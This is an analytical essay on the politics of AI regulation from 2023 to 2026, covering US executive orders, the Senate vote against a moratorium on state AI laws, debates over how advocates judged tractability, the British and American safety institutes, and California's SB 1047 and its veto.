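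Vance took the same message to the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February, where he said the subject was "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety". The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech: keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. Vance also invited other countries to follow the American model and said large companies may be asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, according to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025). Near the end, he added that some safety concerns would remain. Although the speech did not change any law, Vance used it to tell foreign governments what Washington would resist.

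The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order of 11 December, targeted state AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits, federal funding and federal agencies. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states that had them would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Trump's advisers were also to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

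The order describes only one state law, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination. But the Commerce Department also had to look for laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That put California's and New York's frontier-safety laws at particular risk, because they rely largely on disclosure.

Trump could take all of these steps without a vote in Congress, so the election most quickly affected the policies that Biden had also made without one.

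### AI in the 2024 campaign

Voters were mainly concerned with issues other than AI. AP VoteCast surveyed more than 110,000 of them, and *Economy ranked as a top issue* (Boak and Sanders, 2024) reports that about four in ten named the economy and jobs as the country's most important problem, two in ten immigration and one in ten abortion. About half said the future of democracy had influenced their vote more than anything else. AI does not appear among the reported results. Trump mentioned it once in a 92-minute convention speech, to say how much electricity it would need.

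Some of Trump's wealthy supporters did care about AI policy. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) lists taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as the three main reasons the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave for their endorsement. They argued that Biden's order would hand AI to a cartel of large companies, and Horowitz said they had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. But Andreessen called a planned tax on unrealised capital gains the "final straw", so AI rules alone probably did not win Trump their support, let alone the election.

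The second premise is therefore right about why Trump won but misleading about where his AI policy came from. In his first term, Trump signed an order promoting "trustworthy" AI in government, which the Biden administration kept. The promise of repeal came only after Biden issued his own order. In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it an "unsurprising backlash" to a president making AI policy alone. Some opponents of AI regulation had organised against the 2023 policy itself, so they did not simply arrive with the new president.

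### Signs of retreat before November 2024

Some of the opposition to AI regulation was not a response to a Trump administration. California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024, about five weeks before the election. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written to oppose the bill, citing worries about California's "innovation economy". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out that Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a modest safety bill in fifteen months.

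Biden's officials were changing their emphasis too. On 24 October 2024 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave a speech that presented the government as an enabler of frontier AI companies and called for more investment to stay ahead of China. A national security memorandum issued the same day recast a public research programme as a project for national competitiveness. The programme was originally meant to counter the concentration of computing power in a few companies. AI Now opposes this kind of industrial policy and treats the speech and the memorandum as early signs of the retreat. That slightly overstates the case, because the memorandum also gave fostering AI safety as one of its purposes. Biden promoted the industry but kept the reporting duty, which Trump dropped.

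International meetings had been broadening their agendas since 2023. In a London speech that November, while in Britain for the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a faulty algorithm that cost a pensioner his healthcare was not "existential for him". The G7's 2024 documents gave more space to AI's benefits, though they still discussed risks at length. NATO began planning that year to adopt new technologies faster. France started preparing the Paris summit well before the US election.

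A Harris administration would probably have kept Executive Order 14110, which Harris had presented abroad as a model. But Congress had passed no broad AI law under Biden, and Aaron Cooper, a software industry lobbyist, saw "a lot of similarity" between how the Trump and Biden administrations had approached AI. The most likely alternative to Trump's policy was a reporting requirement and voluntary commitments. The licensing system Altman had described to the Senate was no closer in October 2024 than in May 2023.

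### The retreat in other countries

France is the strongest case against the masking argument. It proposed binding rules for general-purpose models, then turned against them 18 months later, in late 2023, under the same president. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former digital minister and early member of Emmanuel Macron's party, warned that the cost of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus finds the French change easier to understand in this light, since a government that had gained a national champion had more to lose from regulation.

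Macron's plans for the Paris summit also suggest that the US election does not fully explain the reversal. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the summit's central themes as innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access to AI for everyone. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* credits Vance with changing the direction of the international debate, but the hosts had already chosen an agenda that suited his speech. The American position was still unusual, since more than 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement calling for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", according to Adamson and Madhani's *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the* (2025).

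Britain fits the masking argument much better. Its government changed in July 2024, but the incoming Labour government was expected to tighten AI regulation. Labour's planned bill would have required companies to give their models to the national AI institute for testing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the government repeatedly delayed the bill for fear of a backlash from the Trump administration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* gives a similar account, citing anonymous Labour sources. Those sources may have been right about the motive, but Labour also wanted economic growth from AI and published a plan for it during the delay.

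The renaming of Britain's AI Security Institute is weaker evidence of retreat than it looks. Although the institute promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, it later said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Those subjects matter, but they are not catastrophic risks.

By autumn 2026 Britain was moving towards regulation again. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency, though the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). Later in October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). In November a parliamentary report, *Guardrails for growth*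 (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), still listed the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models as a gap in British law. Trump was president throughout, so his election did not rule out British regulation. But Washington had by then begun to review some models itself, which made the British proposal less risky.

The European Union's retreat had several causes. In early 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for AI, which France had questioned before Trump's election. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised in Paris to "cut red tape". AI Now attributes the change to a rightward shift in European elections, the growing treatment of AI as a security matter, and pressure from Trump. Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes, and his administration lobbied against implementing the AI Act. The lobbying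 did not stop the European rules that matter most for frontier models. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, including risk assessments for the most powerful ones, took effect on 2 August 2025, as Stanford HAI records.

The G7 is a poor test because the United States is a member and must agree to any joint statement. A statement without the word "safety" may therefore show only what Trump would sign. Sources also disagree about what the 2025 statement contained. Stanford HAI's timeline lists commitments on safety and risk management, whereas Kraus found the statement mainly concerned with strain on power grids and with countries being left behind. Kraus's account is more reliable because it quotes the text.

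### The Senate's vote against a moratorium

The best evidence that demand for regulation survived the election is a Senate vote in the Congress it produced. In May 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's main budget bill. White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

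Opposition to the moratorium had been growing for weeks. The legal blog Inside Privacy lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years, spared some laws on child safety and deepfakes, and made federal broadband money depend on states giving up their other AI rules (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). The deal collapsed within days. Blackburn then joined the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey to remove the whole provision (Route Fifty, 2025, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*).

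The vote count exaggerates how many senators opposed the idea. Cruz voted against his own plan after accepting defeat (Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). Others may also have preferred not to be on the losing side of an unpopular measure. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat and independent opposed the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them to defeat it. The vote shows that at least four were willing. The true number was probably higher, given the 17 governors, but we can't determine it from the vote because the result was already clear.

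This majority united over concerns other than catastrophic risk. Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. Blackburn told the Senate that states were protecting children online and entertainers' names and voices, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Governors and attorneys general also had an interest in keeping their own powers, whatever they thought of AI. Support for a moratorium did not strictly follow party lines. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's AI act, came to favour a federal moratorium.

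The vote also protected laws on catastrophic risk, although the coalition behind it had formed to defend other laws. California had not yet passed its frontier-safety law, and a moratorium could have made it unenforceable. The vote therefore preserved state legislation as the main route by which frontier regulation advanced in 2025. The coalition could not stop the president from acting alone, and the December order revived the threat to withhold broadband money that had been part of Blackburn and Cruz's compromise.

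### Competition, money and the absence of a catastrophe

Competition with China, the most common alternative explanation, made deregulation easier to defend but did not make it necessary. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that set off record losses in the shares of the American chip maker Nvidia. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) notes that China announced an AI investment fund in the same month. But Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order six months before R1 appeared. Both administrations also feared China, and Biden had responded by restricting chip exports while requiring American developers to report to the government.

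Economic hopes explain more of what happened in Europe. Von der Leyen announced in Paris that a European initiative had reached €200 billion in AI investment, and by the summer OpenAI reported more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. In 2023, governments could promise safety before anyone knew how much money was involved. Now they could see what they might lose by regulating too strictly, which is close to the third stage of Downs's cycle.

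No AI catastrophe had occurred by 2025, which must have made the warnings of 2023 seem less urgent, but the effect is hard to isolate. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to limit AI's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of the year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the next conference. Fading alarm could explain that, but so could the end of an unusually busy election year. Meanwhile, the technical evidence of danger grew stronger, and in 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards over concerns about biological weapons. Politicians seem to have been responding more to the lack of disasters than to the evidence about risk.

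### The share that the election can explain

The election's share depends on which part of the reversal is in question. For any single outcome, it can be estimated by comparing the chance of that outcome under Trump (p₁) with the chance if Harris had won (p₀):

share = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The probabilities below are rough judgements from the evidence above.

| Outcome by the end of 2025 | Chance under Trump | Chance under Harris | Share due to the election |
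|---|---|---|---|
| The federal government drops the reporting duty | 95% | 10% | 89% |
| Britain introduces no bill requiring model testing | 95% | 50% | 47% |
| Congress passes no binding law on frontier models | 98% | 85% | 13% |
| France opposes binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The British figure is the least certain. The election's share rises to 79 percent if Labour had an 80 percent chance of introducing its bill under Harris, and falls to 16 percent if that chance was 20 percent. The American figures are more stable. Even if Harris had a one in four chance of dropping the reporting duty, the election would explain about three-quarters of its loss.

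The argument that the 2024 election masked lasting support for AI governance explains the reversal of executive policy well, but it explains the lack of legislation poorly. Most of what Trump removed in January 2025 was policy that one president had made and another could cancel. Congress had not passed the binding law that advocates wanted, so there was no such law to reverse. If the 2024 result was an accident that hid the true level of support, then so was the 2020 result, which put in office the president who signed Executive Order 14110. A federal policy that depends on which party holds the White House has not reached a lasting new level, even if public concern has.

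## Whether advocates misjudged how tractable regulation was

Some critics think advocates overestimated their chances of getting a binding law after ministers and senators agreed in meetings that the risks were serious. Others think advocates in Washington were too timid and wasted the months when officials were most willing to listen. The two criticisms are largely compatible because they are mostly about different kinds of policy.

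### What tractability means for a law

Tractability, the change that a given effort is likely to produce, is a common term in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good with limited money and time, and from which much of the AI safety movement grew. Effective altruists often compare causes by multiplying three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar)

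These ratios measure a problem's scale, its tractability and how neglected it is. If 10 percent more spending on road safety prevented 2 percent of road deaths, the tractability of road safety would be 0.2.

This formula doesn't fit laws well, because a bill that wins 45 of 100 votes doesn't solve 45 percent of the problem. The closest equivalent to the share of the problem solved is the increase in the bill's chance of passing. Campaigners can't observe that chance, so they estimate it from invitations, hearings and friendly remarks. If they treat these as stronger evidence than they are, they will overestimate tractability.

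Even a 5 percent chance of passing a law can justify a campaign if the law would make a catastrophe much less likely. To show that advocates made a mistake, critics need evidence that the advocates overestimated their chances or passed over better uses of their time. Advocates' public demands, such as the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, don't show what they thought was likely, because people often ask for things they don't expect to get.

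### From a meeting to an enforceable rule

Officials can respond to advocates with a meeting, a statement, an institution or an enforceable rule, each harder to deliver than the one before. Most of the gains advocates made in 2023 and 2024 were of the easier kinds.

| Stage | Cost to politicians | Gains in 2023 and 2024 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | A few hours | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's meetings with advocates, Altman's Senate hearing | Officials relied less on advocates to explain AI |
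| Statement | Little, and easy to reverse | The Bletchley Declaration, commitments at Seoul | The US and Britain did not sign the Paris statement |
| Institution | Some money and staff | The British and American safety institutes | Both survived under new names |
| Enforceable rule | Opposition from the companies it binds | Biden's reporting duty, the EU's rules for general-purpose models | Trump revoked the reporting duty, and the EU rules took effect |

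Government statements proved the least durable. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone illustrates how sharply officials' interest rose and fell with the change in name from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to France's "AI Action Summit" in 2025, nominally part of the same series. Because statements are not laws, a government that had warned of catastrophe at Bletchley could turn to other topics fifteen months later without repealing anything.

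The European rules are the main exception to the pattern. But the EU was already negotiating its AI Act before ChatGPT came out, and France had proposed in 2022 that it cover general-purpose models. Supporters of those rules had to add them to an existing bill, while American advocates had to get Congress to start one.

### The odds of passing a bill in Congress

Most bills in Congress fail, whatever their subject. The four AI bills that passed both chambers in 2024 were 1.8 percent of the 221 proposed that year. Some of the four may have been introduced in 2023, since a bill remains pending for a whole two-year Congress, and the four were 1.0 percent of the AI bills proposed in both years combined. Congress enacts roughly 2 percent of all bills introduced, so AI bills did about as badly as others.

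These rates understate what a serious campaign can achieve, because legislators introduce many bills only to make a point and Congress often folds small bills into larger ones that pass. But the average also includes bills that rename post offices, which are easier to pass than laws that bind powerful companies.

Warm words from senators should have raised this estimate only a little. Suppose a bill starts with a 2 percent chance, and that senators speak warmly three times as often about bills that later pass as about bills that later fail. Bayes' rule then triples the odds:

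(2/98) × 3 ≈ 0.061, which is a chance of about 6 percent

The real multiplier is unknown. It would have to be about 50 before the bill became more likely to pass than to fail, and a senator risks too little by offering praise at a hearing for that praise to be such strong evidence. Altman's request for licensing was more surprising, because companies rarely ask the government to license their own products. But he later lobbied against a milder bill in California, which shows that the request committed OpenAI to very little.

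State legislatures were much more promising than Congress, since they passed AI bills at several times the federal rate. But most of those laws required little of AI companies, so a frontier-safety bill was less likely to pass than the average state AI bill.

### Leicht's case that the early successes could not last

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published six days after Vance's speech in Paris, Leicht argues that advocates had succeeded under conditions that no longer existed. In 2023 politicians urgently wanted someone to explain AI and were happy to admit how little they knew. Advocates could bring them leading experts, who would explain AI and warn about its risks. Leicht's main example is Sunak, whose repeated meetings with prominent advocates led to the British institute and the Bletchley summit.

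This method depended on reaching officials first. By 2025 officials knew more about AI, and Leicht suspects they also overestimated how much they knew. They had less use for briefings, so advocates had to argue for particular policies, find allies and spend political capital, as other lobbyists do.

It also depended on seeming neutral. In 2023 an advocate could present AI to conservatives as a national security issue and to liberals as a way to restrain big technology companies. After Biden's executive order and the fight over California's SB 1047, Republicans could dismiss the same proposals as what Democrats had wanted the year before. An aide could also quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

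Having lost these advantages, advocates needed some other way to make politicians care, and Leicht thinks they lacked all three of the usual ones:

- **Public pressure.** Safety rules polled well but few voters put them first. Leicht traces this partly to a choice the movement made at the start, to persuade elites and not the general public. Its organisations, messages and leaders all suited that choice, which made it hard to change course.
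- **A party platform.** A cause that a major party adopts usually gets its turn when the party returns to power, and opponents rarely manage to undo everything it passes. AI safety was associated with Democrats closely enough to suffer when they lost, but no prominent Democrat had campaigned on it, and few objected when Vance disowned it.
- **Cheap measures with support from both parties.** Congress passes some laws quietly because neither party gains by fighting over them, a process with the nickname "Secret Congress". This works only if the measure is cheap. Many safety proposals could be portrayed as slowing growth or helping China, so one party always had a reason to make them a public fight.

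Leicht warned against two responses. One was to accept what Leicht called poisoned wins, such as by supporting broad state AI bills or allying with groups opposed to data centres. This might produce a quick victory, but opponents could then blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause. The other was to rename AI safety "AI security" while asking for the same things, which officials would see through. *AI safety policy won't go on like this*, a reply to Leicht's post, nevertheless welcomed the post as a call for reframing.

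The claim about cheap measures has held up well, as the history of the safety institutes shows. The claim about parties was accurate in February 2025 but less so by late 2026. That October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Adam Schiff's licensing bill followed. Democrats seem to be developing a position on frontier safety, though they have not yet had the power to enact it.

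Leicht's advice to stay out of state fights looks worse. Advocates who had followed it would have given up the one route that worked in 2025, when California and New York passed their frontier-safety laws. Leicht doubted that state legislation could matter much, mentioning Texas in particular, but that argument is weaker for California, where many of the leading companies are based.

Leicht has since become more worried about public pressure than about the lack of it. In the April 2026 essay *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once an AI issue becomes politically prominent, the outcome depends more on the economy and the national mood than on the merits of a policy. Public anger works well for stopping things, such as the moratorium on state laws, but badly for frontier safety, where a clumsy rule might lead companies to keep their best models inside their own laboratories. Leicht would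 therefore settle such rules quietly with industry before voters take an interest. However, companies may see no reason to compromise while voters are quiet. Leicht accepts that advocates who expect nothing from quiet talks have a rational motive for going public, and urges companies to offer a deal before those advocates do so.

### The charge that advocates were too cautious

The opposite criticism is that advocates in Washington were slow to say publicly what they feared, even after ChatGPT had made officials willing to listen. The fullest discussion is *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue from late 2023 between habryka and OliviaJ, two users of the forum LessWrong. OliviaJ had moved to Washington.

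In habryka's account, people working on AI governance had spent about five years urging others not to discuss extinction in public, for fear of looking foolish and spoiling later efforts. Many people stopped taking this advice after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022 and damaged effective altruism's reputation. They wrote the pause letter, the extinction statement and several prominent articles, and in habryka's view these are what moved policy. This might have been possible at least a year earlier, since Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had all shown interest in the subject around 2015.

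OliviaJ was glad that the extinction statement came out and thought the governance specialists would not have written it. But OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have spoken so openly before ChatGPT without the feared backlash, and had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously for raising extinction. The argument about extinction also takes a long time to explain. OliviaJ was often tempted to talk instead about terrorists and biological weapons, which were real concerns and easier to connect to the policy under discussion.

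This habit misled officials even if every statement was true. Officials who hear a calm request to balance innovation and safety will not guess that the speaker thinks everyone might die, so they have no reason to consider drastic measures. A commenter on a later discussion, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, similarly complained that attempts to sound normal misled policymakers into seeing malicious users as the main danger, and that the resulting policies did little about loss of control.

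The evidence that caution delayed policy is weak. GPT-4 and the pause letter came out in the same month, so the timing can't separate the effect of speaking openly from the effect of better models. The dialogue acknowledges this, and habryka offers an alternative explanation in which everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4. The argument is also weaker for the months after ChatGPT than for the years before it. By the end of May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so members of Congress had plenty of warnings even if some advocates in Washington stayed quiet that summer.

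Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, thinks the problem continued long after 2023. Alfour, whose plan for the campaign group ControlAI is to explain extinction risk directly to institutions, says most policymakers have never heard of the risk or of what preventing it would require. In Alfour's view, policy organisations worry too much about respectability because they act as though policymakers need persuading, when nobody has yet informed them. This only partly contradicts Leicht, since a legislator can feel well informed about AI without having heard the case for extinction risk. They disagree about whether politicians are held back by ignorance, in which case explaining the risk plainly should produce laws, or by the lack of any reward for acting, in which case better-informed legislators will still choose other causes.

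### The 17 interviews

*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, published in 2024, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about the movement's past and present errors. Three of them said the movement had underestimated its ability to win over the public and get policy passed. For a long time, most people in the field had treated governance as a dead end and hoped to solve the technical problems themselves. One interviewee attributed this to distrust of governments and little faith in people's ability to coordinate.

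Six wanted better communication with outsiders, but not all of them wanted it to be bolder. Four thought some advocates expressed views that were too extreme or strange. One thought the movement was too afraid of dramatic language such as "AI might take over". Three objected to campaigns for a pause.

The interviewer did not raise every theme with every person, so the other 14 may also have thought policy had received too little attention. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, the interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, before the veto of SB 1047 and Trump's return to office. They show what experts believed while the policy window still seemed open, when the mistake these experts mentioned about tractability was being too pessimistic.

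One commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* defends the earlier neglect of policy, arguing that the movement's first members were technical people with little political skill who would probably have failed and might have done harm. The commenter thinks it made sense to wait until people with political ability joined. The movement may still have misjudged what others could do, even if it was right about its own chances.

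### The safety institutes as a test

The British and American institutes were the advocates' clearest success that went beyond a statement. Both governments set up their institutes without waiting for a new law. The American institute sits inside the Commerce Department, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

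In June 2026, more than two and a half years after the institute's launch, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. The bill is an example of Leicht's Secret Congress. It was cheap and placed no duty on any company, and both parties could vote for it while bills with stronger rules stalled in the same session.

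The institutes' survival also fits Leicht's view that a new name works only if the agenda changes with it. Britain's institute changed its name and narrowed its agenda. The American one has since changed its name a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The reason is probably Trump's September order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes.

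But an institution can survive and still lose much of what made it useful. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November the American centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Being closer to the president may give the staff more influence over which models companies release, but it also makes it harder for them to publish findings the president dislikes.

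Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. The federal framework for testing frontier models, which the White House completed in August 2026, is voluntary. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration had not released its text. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or contractors they choose. The September accord could extend this arrangement. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. The federal government can still get a model withdrawn, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June, but only if the administration in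 office wants to.

Britain is the most likely case of a missed opportunity. A British government with a majority can usually pass its own bills, so the low success rate of bills in Congress doesn't apply there. Advocates had already persuaded the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the risk was serious, and his government could have asked Parliament to give the institute a right of access to models. It did not, and the institute still lacked that right three years later. More forceful advocacy might have changed this, but Sunak, though willing to fund the institute, had said before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate.

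### Which kinds of tractability people misjudged

Before 2023 the movement underestimated what governments would do with a little encouragement. Few people who regarded governance as a dead end would have predicted two government testing bodies, a federal reporting requirement and a summit attended by China within a year of ChatGPT's release. The critics of excessive caution have the stronger case on this point, although ChatGPT probably did more than any open letter to make these developments possible.

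Optimism about binding federal law was the least justified. Nothing that happened in 2023 made a licensing law likely, and frontier bills have moved slowly even with far more political interest behind them. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that a leading House bill was still waiting for committee consideration in late August 2026. It is unclear how many advocates expected such a law in 2023, because few stated a probability. Those who treated the Bletchley Declaration as a lasting commitment were similarly too optimistic about what a statement would achieve.

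Advocates who focused on the institutes judged the politics about right, because such bodies were easy to create and hard to abolish. They may have overestimated how independent a small office inside a government department could remain. State legislation was more promising than either camp recognised. Leicht advised against it, and the dialogue about caution was mostly about Washington.

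## Whether overreach by advocates caused the backlash

Some critics argue that advocates asked for too much too early, and that their demands created an organised opposition, which then made later policy harder to pass. If so, advocates caused some of the resistance they met in 2025.

The argument depends on three claims:

- Advocates demanded more than the evidence or their political support could carry.
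- Less opposition would have formed if they had demanded less.
- The additional opposition made later laws weaker or slower to arrive.

California's SB 1047 is the best test of whether overreach caused the backlash, because it was the advocates' most ambitious bill to reach a governor, and the same governor considered a second frontier-safety bill a year later.

### What SB 1047 would have required

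State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models if their training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was the same as in Biden's executive order. The bill also covered new versions of such models if the further training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost the developer more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but not the two cost limits.

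The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

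Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full one on request. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to report safety incidents and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

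Other parts protected whistleblowers, created a Board of Frontier Models, and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. Companies that rented out very large amounts of computing power had to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

SB 1047 went well beyond Biden's reporting duty but stopped short of the licensing Altman had proposed to the Senate. Each developer would decide for itself whether a model was safe enough to release, and the attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules.

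### Opposition grew as the bill became milder

The early drafts were harsher. Ball (2024), in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, objected that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability". Such a guarantee is hard to give for a general-purpose tool. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in an interview published by the firm that start-ups and investors felt "blindsided".

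Legislators amended the bill ten times. The final version required "reasonable care" instead of a guarantee, and a board replaced the planned Frontier Model Division. The newsletter From the New World said this last change abolished the division in name only.

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records growing opposition to the bill as its demands became milder. No senator voted against it in committee in April and May, and it passed the Senate 32–1 on 21 May. Opposing votes in the three Assembly committees that summer rose from none to one to three. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the milder, amended text 30–9 the next day.

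The amendments did not reduce opposition, as they should have if opposition depended on how much the bill demanded. One explanation is that opponents organised against the early drafts and never revised their opinion. Kohler and Klaus (2024) partly take this view in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. They think the perjury penalties, and unfamiliar language that might have affected openly released models, made the bill a "lightning rod". The other explanation is that companies would have fought any enforceable version and needed time to reach legislators.

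### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Three organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that contributed the idea of a public computing cluster. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. Anthropic gave qualified support after legislators adopted some of its suggestions. According to the AI Now Institute, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain.

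Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator, Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer wrote that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" and endanger openly released models.

Californians favoured SB 1047 by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Measured by votes and polls, the bill had plenty of political support, but it did not have the governor's.

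Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for risky or sensitive purposes. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." Earlier that month he had told a conference that the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*.

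Alexander, who supported the bill, did not believe the official explanation. Opponents had demanded assurances that the bill would spare small developers, and nobody had asked Newsom to reject it for sparing them. Alexander suspected the influence of wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall campaign in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. Their access to Newsom is only circumstantial evidence that they changed his mind.

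Alexander also used share prices to argue that the bill had never threatened the industry. On the next trading day Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of whatever damage investors expected from it. But a gain of 1 percent could easily disappear in a day's ordinary price movements, and that would correspond to expected damage of

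1% / 0.33 ≈ 3%

of the companies' value. The test therefore rules out a disaster for large companies but not a substantial cost. It also reveals little about start-ups, whose shares do not trade publicly.

### The case that advocates went too far

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the bluntest version of the overreach argument in Techdirt's *2024* (2024). Weiss-Blatt argues that "doomers" frightened politicians in 2023, used the fear to demand strict controls, and met a backlash once those controls took legal form. The article lists demands from many organisations. The Center for AI Safety had proposed banning openly released models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted to prohibit models more capable than GPT-3. A plan called *A Narrow Path* asked for a 20-year pause.

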